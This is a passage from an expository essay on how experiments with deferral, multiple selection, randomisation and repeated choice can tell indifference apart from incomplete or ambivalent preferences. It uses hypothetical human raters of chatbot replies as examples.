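| x and z | Each half of the time |
| y and z | Always y |
| x, y and z | x half of the time, y half of the time, never z |

Indifference alone can't explain these choices. If x were tied with both y and z, then y and z would be tied with each other, but she always chooses y over z. She also violates the stricter condition, because she sometimes picks z over x and sometimes picks x from all three, but never picks z from all three. She satisfies the weaker condition, which would require her to sometimes pick z from all three only if she sometimes picked it over each of the others in a pair, because she never picks z over y. Her choices therefore fit a ranking with gaps, in which y is above z and x is unranked against both.

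*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives a travel example with the same structure. Someone chooses Rome over Paris half the time. She always chooses Rome plus $1 over Rome, but chooses Rome plus $1 over Paris only half the time. Birnbaum describes her as indifferent between the cities. By Eliaz and Ok's criterion she isn't, because she prefers Rome plus $1 to Rome but not to Paris.

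### Other ways to produce the same choices

A person with a complete ranking and a discrimination threshold could also make the choices in the table. Let y be worth 1, x 0.5 and z 0, and let her threshold be 0.6. The gaps between x and y and between x and z are both 0.5, so she can't reliably notice them and picks at random from either pair. The gap between y and z is 1, so she always takes y. Offered all three, she rejects z because it is noticeably worse than y, and picks at random between x and y. Under Eliaz and Ok's criterion, x and y would be incomparable for her, although she merely can't detect which is better.

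Ok and Tserenjigmid show that bounded random errors have a similar effect. In their example, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a person, and each value randomly rises or falls by 0.7 whenever the person chooses. The person can choose the worst option over the middle one (1.7 to 1.3) and the middle one over the best (2.7 to 2.3), but never the worst over the best, because 1.7 is less than 2.3. Indifference can't explain these choices, but a lack of strict preference can, even though the person's underlying values are fixed and clearly ordered.

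Conflicting values can produce such choices too. Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that a person picks an attribute at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until no attribute distinguishes the remaining options. Suppose the grief rater chooses this way among a frank reply, a consoling reply, and a consoling reply that also offers practical help. He always takes the helpful consoling reply over the plain one, because it has everything the plain one has and more. When either consoling reply is paired with the frank one, he sometimes picks the consoling reply and sometimes the frank one. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that a lack of strict preference can explain any choices made by Tversky's method, which they find surprising because the method doesn't involve a ranking.

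The table rules out strict indifference but leaves near-equal value, incomparability and ambivalence as possible causes. Adding a fourth option helps rule out near-equal value, because a single scale with a threshold can't explain a failed two-sided improvement test.

### Slips, rare choices and trivial passes

Anyone who chooses each option in every menu at least some of the time passes Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for indifference. Bradley–Terry probabilities are never exactly zero, so a person who follows that model passes even if one option scores far above another. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time can also pass, but Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more likely that she prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. They recommend treating a pass as necessary but not sufficient for explaining choices by indifference, and they give the same warning about their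 test for a lack of strict preference.

A few mistakes can therefore change the test's result. Suppose the person in the table clicks z by accident once when she sees it with y, and once when she sees all three. She has now sometimes chosen every option from every menu, so indifference can explain all her choices. Too few repetitions create the opposite problem. Someone who picks z over y 1% of the time has a 90% chance of never doing so in ten attempts, in which case a researcher would record that she always prefers y.

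The frequencies of her choices can rule out more explanations. Suppose she picks y over z 90% of the time instead of always, picks y more often than z when all three are available, and still splits evenly between x and each of the others. She passes the indifference test trivially. But Ok and Tserenjigmid also describe a person who has a complete ranking and sometimes experiments with worse options. They assume that such a person tries an option less often the lower she ranks it, so an even split between two options means a tie. She would then have to rank x level with both y and z, but y above z because she picks it more often, which is impossible in a complete ranking. The Bradley–Terry model fails too, since equal scores for x and y, and for x and z, would imply an even split between y and z. A threshold could still explain her choices if she guesses when the difference between two options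 is below it, and picks the worse option 10% of the time when the difference is above it.

### Offering the grief rater a compromise

Menus of three options can sometimes distinguish changing values from a stable but incomplete ranking. Suppose the company adds a middling reply that hints at the truth and offers some comfort. On days when the grief rater values honesty most, he ranks the frank reply first, the middling one second and the consoling one last. On other days, he reverses this ranking.

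When he sees only two replies, he picks the middling one over the frank one on his kinder days, and over the consoling one on his more honest days. But he never picks it when all three are available, because it is always his second choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a similar pair of opposed rankings as an example of choices that a lack of strict preference can't explain. Someone with a fixed ranking who sometimes picks the middling reply over each of the others should also sometimes pick it from all three.

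The result depends on how good the middling reply is. If it is good enough and the grief rater's weights vary continuously, it will be his favourite on days when he values honesty and kindness about equally. He will then sometimes pick it from all three, as someone with no ranking might. A torn person might also pick it every time because he can't bear to abandon either value. The company would learn most from a rater who often picks the middling reply when offered two replies but almost never when offered all three.

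### Reversals that go together

None of these tests uses the order of the choices, although a frame of mind can last for several choices. Suppose the grief rater judges two cases in each sitting, one from the user whose father died and one from a user who asks whether her dog would have lived if she had called the vet sooner. On days when he puts honesty first, he picks the frank reply in both cases, and on other days he picks the consoling one in both. Over many sittings he splits evenly on each case, but his two choices in a sitting always match. If he guessed independently on each case, they would match about half of the time, and the chance of a match in 15 or more of 20 sittings would be about 2%.

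The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error models allow for both lasting changes of preference and momentary mistakes. In the simplest version, a person truly prefers A in a proportion *p* of sessions and B in the rest. She keeps the same preference throughout a session, but names the wrong option with probability *e*. If she sees the pair twice in a session, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{A both times})=p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2,\qquad P(\text{reversal})=2e(1-e).$$

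The probability of a reversal doesn't depend on *p*. A researcher can therefore estimate the error rate *e* from reversals within sessions and then work out how often the true preference changes. For example, if a person reverses 18% of her choices within sessions, *e* is 10%.

Suppose the grief rater's *p* is 50% and his *e* is 5%, while the summary rater guesses afresh each time:

| | Reversals within a session | Reversals between sessions far apart |
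|---|---|---|
| Grief rater | 9.5% | 50% |
| Summary rater | 50% | 50% |

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes a hypothetical person who chooses between A and B twice in each of 20 blocks and picks B 60% of the time overall. If all her choices were independent, her two choices would differ in 48% of the blocks. They never differ, because she always picks A in the first eight blocks and B in the remaining twelve.

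Real people sometimes behave rather like this. Birnbaum reports that he and Jeffrey Bahra found individuals who reversed their choices on all 20 problems from one block to another. If a person's choices are independent and her choice rates stay fixed, her chance of reversing on any one problem is at most 50%, so her chance of reversing on all 20 is less than one in a million.

In his 2021 experiment, Birnbaum asked students to choose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. They completed 30 sessions and saw each pair twice in every session, with the positions swapped. He excluded two students whose answers were close to random and analysed the other 22. Half of the 22 made the same choice both times within a session at least 90% of the time. For 12 of the 22, he could reject the hypothesis that responses were independent. Twenty-one tended to reverse their choices more often between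 sessions that were further apart, though the trend wasn't statistically significant for all of them.

This is good evidence that people's choices can depend on a state that lasts for a while. But the students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, so they may have been changing strategy as they learned the task, and their choices probably had little to do with deep values. One student reversed between one and five of her 12 choices in each of the first 21 sessions. In the last eight she was perfectly consistent, but she chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time. No ranking fits those choices, so even perfect consistency on every pair doesn't prove that a person has a ranking.

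In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan model preferences that drift because the quantities behind them, such as a person's attitude to risk, vary randomly over time. If the grief rater's weight on honesty drifts slowly, his repeated choices should match more often after an hour than after a month, whereas independent guesses would match equally often after either delay. The participants who rejudged answers from their own ChatGPT history did so only once, so their judgments can't show whether their preferences drifted.

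True-and-error models are poorly suited to telling the three causes apart because they assume that a person truly prefers one option at any given moment, which leaves out indifference and missing rankings. If either the summary rater or the explanation rater guesses each time, the model assigns that rater an error rate of 50%, even though the rater has made no mistakes. At that rate, all four pairs of answers are equally likely whatever *p* is, so nobody can estimate which option the rater prefers or how often.

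The models also treat every reversal within a session as an error. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* describes 48 simulations, some of which let true preferences change within sessions. The usual analysis still did well at distinguishing people with transitive preferences from people without them, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish a mistake from a quick change of mind.

Correlated reversals do not prove ambivalence either. The explanation rater may decide at the start of each session that she is in the mood for something vivid, and judge every pair that way without feeling any conflict. Even the summary rater may favour the left-hand option all morning. Swapping the positions of the options would reveal the summary rater's habit but not the explanation rater's mood. An ambivalent rater may also show no correlation, if a fresh sample of considerations comes to mind for each pair.

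### How long a choice takes

Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that decision times can reveal preferences that choice rates leave uncertain. They assume that the values a person puts on two options vary from one occasion to the next, and that she decides faster when the two values are further apart.

Suppose that, for one person, A is better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B is better by 3 on the other 40%. She picks A more often, but B is better on average by 0.6, so her choice rate alone would be misleading. Her decision times would give a warning, because she chooses faster when the gap is larger and so picks B faster than A. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors prove that A is at least as good on average if, within every time limit, she makes at least as many A choices as B choices. The choices made within a time limit are those where the gap is at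 least a certain size. If A is favoured at least as often as B among these choices for every limit, the average can't favour B. In the example, a short limit includes only B choices, so the condition fails.

If the variation is also symmetric around its average, decision times can measure how strong a preference is. Suppose a rater picks A 80% of the time, and A's average lead is *d*. B is ahead on 20% of occasions, so by symmetry A is ahead by more than 2*d* on another 20%. These are the fastest quarter of her A choices, so the cutoff between them and her slower A choices is her decision time when the lead is exactly 2*d*. A researcher can find the corresponding time for another pair, and the pair with the shorter time has the larger average lead. This comparison works only if a given lead produces the same decision time in both pairs, which is doubtful when one pair of chatbot answers takes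 longer to read.

When choices split evenly and the variation is symmetric, the average lead is zero at any choice speed, but speed could still help identify the cause. If the grief rater thinks mainly about honesty one day and mainly about kindness the next, the gap is large on both days and he should choose quickly. If the summary rater has to search for a tiny difference, he should choose slowly. On these assumptions, quick choices that split evenly suggest that strong values are alternating, while slow ones suggest that the options are nearly equal in value.

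However, the summary rater may realise that either summary will do and pick one immediately. The grief rater may consider both honesty and kindness and take a long time. Speed also changes with practice, as it did for Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants.

Experiments on attribute conflict gave mixed evidence on whether conflict itself slows people down. They measured judgements of single options, so they don't directly show how conflict affects a choice between two. In the experiment with lines on a screen, where people had no conflicting values to weigh, they tended to choose faster when they were right than when they were wrong. That fits the idea that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options.

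The two ideas make opposite predictions when the stakes rise on both sides. If the grief rater puts 60% of the weight on honesty, the frank reply's overall lead is 0.2 in the earlier haircut case and 1 in the case of the user whose father died. If only the overall lead affects his speed, he should decide faster about the death. If conflict slows him down, he may well decide more slowly. But he might also take longer because he wants to be careful with a grieving person, and his decision times wouldn't show whether care or conflict slowed him down.

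## Experiments that let people postpone a choice or pick several options

People who are forced to choose always pick an option, even if they have no view about which is better. Researchers can avoid this by letting people postpone the choice for a small fee.

Suppose a shopper can take A now, take B now, or pay 30p to decide in an hour. If she is indifferent, she'll be equally happy with either, so paying leaves her 30p worse off. If she has no ranking of them, she might pay in the hope that an hour's thought will produce one, or because she doesn't want to commit yet.

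She also shouldn't pay if the two options are nearly equal in value. If one is worth 40p more to her but she can't tell which, guessing costs her 20p on average, so even an hour that was certain to reveal the better option wouldn't be worth 30p. The difference would have to exceed 60p for paying to make sense.

Paying to postpone is therefore evidence against indifference. It is weaker evidence for incomparability, because someone with a complete ranking may pay if she expects to change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance she'll end up valuing A £1 more than B, and a 20% chance she'll end up valuing B £3 more than A. On average she values A 20p more, so she would take A if she had to choose now. But waiting lets her take B if she turns out to prefer it, which is worth 60p on average. Economists call this a preference for flexibility. A person without a ranking also doesn't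 have to postpone, since she can pick an option arbitrarily.

### Compact disc players and pens

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones in the shop, and bought neither. He would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir looked for the same behaviour in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale while thinking of buying a compact disc player. Different groups saw different offers:

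| On offer | Would buy the Sony | Would buy the Aiwa | Would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Sony on sale at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa on sale at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Anyone who would buy the Sony rather than wait should still buy something when a good Aiwa is also on sale. So at least 66% of the second group should have bought a player, but only 54% did. Indifference between the two players can't explain this, because an indifferent buyer would be happy to buy either one. The number of players can't explain it either, since people were least likely to wait when the second player was clearly worse.

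However, Tversky and Shafir worded the option to defer as waiting "until you learn more about the various models". People might take a surprisingly low price on a top-of-the-line player as a sign that there was more to learn, so even someone with a complete ranking could sensibly wait. The choices were also hypothetical.

Another of their experiments used real rewards. They paid people $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and then let them swap the money for a metal pen worth about $2. Only 25% kept the money. When people could swap it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens of similar value, 53% kept it. People had little to learn about the pens, so this is better evidence that a difficult comparison puts people off choosing. But they couldn't come back for a pen later, so those who kept the money were avoiding the choice rather than postponing it.

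### Paying to decide later

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer's *Are Preferences Complete?* (2006) reports an experiment in which people could choose between two lotteries immediately or pay a small amount to choose later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded from the number who paid that preferences were significantly incomplete. Indifference does not easily explain this result, but a preference for flexibility could also have led people to pay.

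*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could postpone at a cost. The menus were all 26 possible combinations of two or more sets of headphones from a group of five. The two experiments had 161 and 121 participants, and one in four won a prize. In the first experiment, people learned more about the headphones before their final decision, so they had a good reason to postpone even if their preferences were complete.

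Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who could postpone made more consistent choices when they did choose. Most of those who postponed departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, and a model with incomplete preferences described most of them better. But participants could name only one set of headphones at a time, so anyone indifferent between two sets could not show it.

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) suggests that making people name a single option may itself cause inconsistent choice. He let participants select several tasks from a menu, paid them a fixed bonus for each extra task they selected, and then gave them one of their selections at random. The bonus gives an indifferent person a reason to select every tied option, but it can also lead people who aren't indifferent to select several. If the bonus is 10p and someone values one task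 15p more than another, adding the worse task costs her 7.5p on average and earns her 10p, so she'll select both.

### Fifty menus of gift cards

Gerasimou let people pick several options and postpone a choice in an experiment with 282 people at the University of St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. He offered them six bundles, each of two £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants. Everyone saw 50 menus once each: 15 with two bundles, 20 with three and 15 with four. Half the participants had to select at least one bundle from every menu, while the other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

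Everyone started with £2.40. At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 menus at random, and the participant received a bundle from it on these terms:

| Earlier decision at that menu | What the participant received |
|---|---|
| Selected some of the bundles | A bundle of her choice, with £2.40 if she had selected it earlier and £1.20 if she hadn't |
| Selected every bundle | A random bundle from the menu, with £2.40 |
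| Postponed | A bundle of her choice, with £2.10 |

Someone who was indifferent between all the bundles on a menu could therefore select them all without losing anything, but someone who preferred one of them had a reason to leave out the rest, since she might otherwise receive a worse bundle.

Postponing cost 30p, but only if that menu came up, so the average cost was 0.6p. An indifferent person still had no reason to pay it, but a cost this small wouldn't deter someone who just wanted to try the other button.

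Gerasimou excluded nine people, five because they always postponed and four because they always selected everything. Of the remaining 135 people who could postpone, 69 did so at least once. They postponed 12% of the time when there were two bundles, 7% when there were three and 4% when there were four.

### Two ways to choose without a ranking

Gerasimou compared each person's decisions with ordinary utility maximisation and two models of incomplete preferences. In the model of *undominated choice*, a person selects every option that isn't worse than another option on the menu. In the model of *dominant choice*, the person selects an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and postpones the choice if there is no such option.

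The two models make different predictions for the explanation rater, who prefers the improved vivid explanation x+ to the original x but ranks neither against the rigorous explanation y. The table compares her with someone who finds x and y equally good:

| Options offered | Indifferent between x and y | No ranking, undominated choice | No ranking, dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and x+ | x+ | x+ | x+ |
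| x and y | x and y | x and y | Postpones |
| x, x+ and y | x+ | x+ and y | Postpones |

If a person follows undominated choice, she selects both x and y from the pair whether she is indifferent between them or can't compare them, so that choice can't distinguish the two cases. Her choice from the larger menu can, because she keeps y and drops x, and if she were indifferent she would keep both or drop both. This applies Eliaz and Ok's criterion to people who can select several options, though her choices still can't prove the criterion wrong.

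Under the dominant choice model, offering a person just two options is enough to distinguish indifference from incomparability. She selects both if she is indifferent and neither if she can't rank them. The model's weakness is its assumption that a person who can't rank the options always postpones the choice. If she sometimes selects both and leaves the result to chance, her choice will be mistaken for indifference.

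### How many people each model fits

Gerasimou looked for the ranking that came closest to each person's 50 decisions. For each menu, he measured the distance between the set of options she selected and the set that the ranking says she should have selected:

$$\text{distance}=1-\frac{\text{number of options in both sets}}{\text{number of options in either set}}.$$

Suppose a ranking puts *a* and *b* joint first and *c* last. If a person selects both *a* and *b* from the three, the distance is 0. Selecting only *a* gives a distance of 0.5, and selecting only *c* gives 1. Gerasimou counted a model as fitting someone if, for at least one ranking, her distances totalled no more than 5 over the 50 menus. When utility maximisation tied with another model, he classified the person under utility maximisation.

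These are the results in the December 2024 version of his paper:

| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could postpone (135 people) | Everyone (273 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) | 91 (33%) |
| Undominated choice | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 (27%) | 37 (14%) |
| None of them | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) | 122 (45%) |

Models of incomplete preferences therefore fit 22% of people best. The summary published with the data, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), gives the same overall shares.

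The shares depend heavily on how strict the test is. An October 2022 version of the paper covered only the people who had to choose. It counted any departure from the predicted set as one full mistake but allowed up to 15 mistakes. On that test, utility maximisation fitted 100 of the 138 people (72%), compared with 61 in the later version.

Many people's rankings contained both ties and gaps, so the same person can be indifferent between two bundles and undecided between two others. For 30 of the 37 people whom dominant choice fitted best, the closest ranking had at least one tie. Of the 23 people whom undominated choice fitted best, 16 had rankings in which Eliaz and Ok's criterion could separate indifference from indecision.

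The result for dominant choice is less impressive than it looks, though. Neither utility maximisation nor undominated choice allows for postponement, so every postponement adds a full point to their distance, and neither can fit anyone who postponed more than five times. Dominant choice was the only model that could fit people who postponed that often, whatever their reason. The models with incomplete preferences are also more flexible, because there are 4,683 possible complete rankings of six bundles but 209,527 once the ranking may have gaps.

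Gerasimou checked whether the dominant choice model would fit almost anyone who postponed at those menus. For each of the 37 people, he simulated 10,000 others who postponed at the same menus and chose bundles at random from the remaining menus. All 37 fitted the model much better than nearly all of their simulated counterparts. This rules out random selection, but a more serious alternative explanation is that people have a complete ranking, make occasional mistakes and sometimes postpone because they are tired.

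He also fitted the models separately to the first and last 25 decisions. Of the 74 people who could postpone and whose choices fitted one of the models, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in both halves. Seventeen switched from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, and eight switched the other way. Twenty-five decisions may be too few to classify people reliably. Some people may also have worked out a ranking as they chose, as Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants may have done.

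### Does forced choice cause the inconsistency?

Gerasimou, like Costa-Gomes and colleagues, found more consistent choices among people who could postpone choosing. He ignored the postponements and measured how far people's other decisions were from utility maximisation, with ties allowed. The median distance was 3.5 for people who could postpone and 5.0 for those who couldn't. Seventeen of the 135 people who could postpone were perfectly consistent, compared with five of the 138 who had to choose.

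Part of this gap could arise without any effect on how people choose. Someone who postpones at the menus she finds hardest leaves only the easier ones for the researcher to count. The 17 perfectly consistent people fit this explanation, since 14 of them had postponed at least once. Forcing people to choose may only add difficult menus to the count, revealing difficulty that was already there. But it may also make people careless or lead them to adopt arbitrary rules, in which case their choices at the easier menus may become less consistent too.

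Gerasimou found some evidence that people use arbitrary rules. People who had to choose tended to select bundles nearer the top of the list than people who could postpone did. It would help to know whether the two groups were equally consistent on menus where very few people wanted to postpone, because postponing can remove few hard decisions from those menus.

The menus with two bundles suggest what undecided people do when they have to answer:

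| Decision when two bundles were on offer | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Selected one bundle | 84% | 75% |
| Selected both | 16% | 14% |
| Postponed | – | 12% |

The option to postpone reduced single selections by about nine percentage points and double selections by about three. If the two groups were otherwise alike, most postponements replaced a single selection. Without that option, people who had no ranking were therefore more likely to appear to prefer one bundle than to appear indifferent, even though they could easily have selected both.

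### Other reasons to postpone

People may postpone because they don't like anything on offer. Tversky and Shafir's shoppers may have waited because neither player appealed to them, although this wouldn't explain why adding a good player made more of them wait. Gerasimou's participants didn't have this reason to postpone, because they eventually had to take a bundle from the menu either way, and every bundle contained £20 of gift cards for places near the university.

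Participants might also have postponed to save effort. Gerasimou made this less attractive by putting "I'm not choosing now" at the bottom of the list, where people often had to scroll to reach it, and by making everyone stay for at least 50 minutes. People who postponed took about 6 seconds on average with two bundles, 10 with three and 13 with four, so they seem to have looked at the bundles first. But some may have looked at them and then given up because they were tired.

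Postponements became less common as menus grew, so having too many options is a poor explanation for them. But dominant choice doesn't obviously predict that decline either. If someone prefers two of the six bundles to the other four but doesn't rank those two against each other, she should postpone whenever both are on the menu. Both appear in one of the 15 menus of two, four of the 20 menus of three, and six of the 15 menus of four.

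The payment rules may explain the decline. In a menu of three, she could select both favourites, keep the full £2.40, and leave the difficult choice between them until the end, when she would face it only if that menu came up. In a menu of two, selecting both meant that chance would decide, so she had to pay if she wanted to choose later herself.

This makes it harder to interpret multiple selections from larger menus. People who could postpone selected exactly two bundles from 43% of the menus of three. Some were presumably indifferent between them, but others may have been undecided and keeping their options open. Gerasimou accepts that his rules let people include inferior bundles, but argues that they would gain nothing and waste effort by doing so. That is true of people who know which bundles are inferior, but someone who isn't sure yet gains the chance to decide later for free. A researcher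 could remove this advantage by always drawing at random from the selected bundles. Gerasimou considered this but rejected it to keep his design comparable with the headphone experiments.

None of these designs isolates ambivalence. A person who already knows which of two things she'll take might still pay to postpone the choice, because she cares deeply about both and dreads giving up the one she won't take. Choosing between gift cards is unlikely to cause much of this dread.

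### Asking people whether they can compare

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people directly to compare gambles, with separate answers for being indifferent between two gambles and being unable to rank them. To give people a reason to answer carefully, they used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and based payments on the estimates. Someone who reported indifference when she was unable to rank the gambles would therefore give them false information about what to choose for her.

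In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, about 40% of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, though not often. This was about as common when participants knew the probabilities as when they had to judge them. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that participants were unsure mainly about what they wanted, and less about what was likely to happen.

They also found more inconsistencies and preference reversals when they forced people to choose, which agrees with the headphone and gift-card experiments. When they included indirect signs of incompleteness, the share of people with incomplete preferences rose from about 40% to as much as 98%. The higher figure is an upper limit because it treats those signs as gaps in a ranking, and some of them could be mistakes or changes of mind. The lower figure depends on people recognising and admitting that they have no ranking. Some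 people who picked one gift-card bundle when forced to, but would have postponed if allowed, might not have called themselves undecided.

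## Experiments that let people randomise

People who postpone a choice may hope to learn more or expect to change their minds, which is one of the main problems with the deferral experiments. Researchers who sell people coin tosses avoid this problem, because a coin toss provides neither new information nor time to reconsider.

Suppose a shopper values A and B at exactly £10 each, and can pay 5p to have a coin decide which one she gets. She gets something worth £10 however it lands, so paying only loses her 5p. If A is worth 40p more to her but she can't tell, the coin is no better than guessing, which is free. If she knows she prefers A, she should take it. Paying for a coin toss is therefore evidence against both indifference and a small difference in value that she can't detect.

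An undecided person may pay for the coin toss to avoid the decision, while someone else may pay because the toss is a hedge. Suppose the grief rater scores the frank reply 5 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and the consoling reply 0 for honesty and 5 for kindness. If he judges each reply by its lower score, both get 0. A coin toss between them averages 2.5 on each value, so he ranks the toss above either reply. He might also mix the replies himself by picking the frank one on one occasion and the consoling one on the next. Economists call this deliberate randomisation, and it is another possible cause of inconsistent choice.

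The hedge is odd because, once the coin has landed, the user gets one reply, which serves only one of the two values. A rater who hedges this way must care about giving each value a chance, and not only about which reply the user reads.

### Changing an answer on purpose

If people change their answers because they want to randomise, they should do so even when they know the question is the same. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles. In the first part, the students made the same ten choices between lotteries several times, with the repeats far apart and unannounced. In a later part, they were told that they would answer seven of the questions three times in a row. The computer picked one round from the two parts to pay out, so a student who chose A twice and B once in those three answers in effect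 asked for a two-in-three chance of A.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. On the hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, the median student took 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two. Repeat answers took about as long when one lottery was obviously better. A new mood or a fresh attempt to value the lotteries is a poor explanation for a switch made that quickly, although Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data can't rule out tastes that fluctuate from one second to the next.

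Another 23% of the students switched only when the repetitions were far apart, as we'd expect if their tastes varied or they made mistakes. So people in the same experiment may have been inconsistent for different reasons.

At the end, the students explained in their own words why they had switched. Two coders agreed on how to classify 52 of those who had switched on consecutive repetitions. They classified 41 as having switched deliberately, six as having changed their minds, and only one as indifferent. But one of the answers they counted as deliberate was "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". An indifferent person could easily have written that, because she loses nothing by switching and so may do it on purpose.

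Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as the explanation because exact ties should be rare and occur only between lotteries with very similar expected utilities. When a hard question was repeated in a row, 38% of the students changed their answer even though the two lotteries had the same expected value. On another hard question, where the expected values differed by 36 cents, 48% did. This is a good argument against exact ties but a weaker one against near-equal value, because someone with a high discrimination threshold would treat many unequal pairs as ties.

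The coin is a better test because students had to pay for it. For each question in the first part, they could spend 5 cents once to have the computer choose between the lotteries by tossing a fair coin. Twenty-nine per cent bought at least one toss, mostly on hard questions. Four per cent bought one even where one lottery was better whatever happened, so some purchases were probably made by mistake or out of curiosity.

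Far fewer students bought a coin toss than switched answers when the same question was repeated in a row. Perhaps many of those who switched were indifferent and didn't think a toss was worth 5 cents. Or perhaps they wanted to randomise but could do it in their heads for nothing.

In a smaller experiment, 57 students chose three times in a row between two ways of dividing money. One gave $13 each to the student and two others. The other gave the student $17, a second person $27 and a third person $1. Forty-two per cent switched. This choice is closer to the grief rater's problem than a choice between lotteries is, since one option is more equal and the other has a larger total. But nobody had to pay to mix the options, so indifference could also explain the switching.

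### Mixing over a wide range of amounts

If people randomise between two options because they are exactly tied, improving one option should make them stop. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave students a list of choices between a lottery and a sure amount of money. The lottery was always an even chance of $20 or nothing, while the sure amount rose from nothing to $20 down the list. In each row, students chose a whole number from 0 (the money for certain) to 10 (the lottery for certain). Choosing 3, for example, gave them a 30% chance of the lottery and a 70% chance of the money.

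A student who finds the lottery exactly as good as $8 might mix in the $8 row, but she should take the lottery in every row above it and the money in every row below. Of the 148 students in the analysis, 72% mixed in more than one row, on average from $5.3 to $11.9. Even if we count only rows where a student gave each option at least a 40% chance, 53% mixed in more than one row, on average from $8.3 to $10.9.

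This resembles the small-improvement test. A student with the average range prefers $11 to $6, but at both amounts she won't commit to either the lottery or the money. Someone with a ranking loses by mixing that far from a tie. If the lottery is worth $8 to her, an even split between it and $11 costs her $1.50 on average when that row counts.

Near-equal value could explain the ranges only if people found it very hard to compare a lottery with a sum of money, which is possible because dissimilar options are harder to compare. Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that noise explains their results. Random errors in each row would have made the numbers rise and fall, but 85% of the students with a range gave numbers that never rose as the sure amount increased. However, a student might also have used the numbers to report how confident she was, answering 8 when she was fairly sure that the lottery was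 better and 5 when she had no idea. Her numbers would then fall smoothly even if she did not want chance to decide.

The students also completed ordinary lists, where they had to take the lottery or the money in every row. Some switched back and forth instead of switching once. Agranov and Ortoleva stress that nearly all of the students who did this also had ranges, but so did most students overall. Of the 117 who had a range on at least one list, 45 (38%) switched back and forth at least once, compared with six of the 31 (19%) who never had one. The other 72 students with ranges never switched back and forth, so people who like to randomise aren't necessarily inconsistent.

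Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani find that explicitly asking for a mixture of options is a different behaviour from choosing inconsistently when a choice is repeated, and that being nearly indifferent between the options explains much of the inconsistency. Adeney attributes most of the mixing to stochastic choice. If Adeney is right, many people who ask for a mixture don't have a settled preference for one.

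How often people randomise also depends on how researchers offer the option. In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), participants chose 21 times between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. They won €15 if a ball drawn from the urn they picked was the colour they had chosen. They knew how many balls of each colour were in the first urn, and these numbers changed by five from one choice to the next. Nobody in the room knew the colours in the second urn. Instead of picking an urn, participants could tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random draw would pick one for them.

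Someone who thinks the second urn gives her a 45% chance of winning should be indifferent only when the first has 45 winning balls. Yet 48% of the 35 participants analysed ticked the middle option at least twice. The researchers excluded another 20 people who had made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list. When a sure €7.50 replaced the second urn, 90% of a new group ticked the middle option at most once.

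That last result is hard to reconcile with the ranges of $5.3 to $11.9, which also came from choices between a lottery and a sure sum. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that the wording or the lack of any mixture other than 50–50 may have put people off. An undecided person might well avoid declaring herself indifferent. But a scale from 0 to 10 may also encourage people to use the middle numbers.

### Money against fair treatment

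Lotteries involve little conflict between deep values. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A low offer therefore creates a conflict between her interest in money and her wish for fair treatment.

The 96 receivers first said whether they would accept each possible offer from €0 to €10. They then went through the offers again and chose a probability of accepting each one, in steps of 10%. Under expected utility theory, a receiver with complete preferences should mix (choose a probability strictly between 0% and 100%) on one offer at most, where the money exactly makes up for the unfairness. But 86.5% mixed on at least two offers, and the average receiver mixed on about five of the 11. Mixing was most common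 at €5, which half of them had accepted when they had to say yes or no.

Ong and Qiu explain this with a receiver who has two ways of valuing the result and goes by whichever gives the lower score. With illustrative numbers, if she accepts an offer of €*a* with probability *p*, the two scores are

$$\text{money}=pa,\qquad \text{fairness}=10-p(20-2a).$$

The best mixture is the one that makes the two scores equal:

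| Offer | Score if she accepts | Score if she rejects | Score of the best mixture | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | −6 | 0 | 1.1 (accepts 56% of the time) | 1.1 |
| €5 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 (accepts 67% of the time) | 3.3 |
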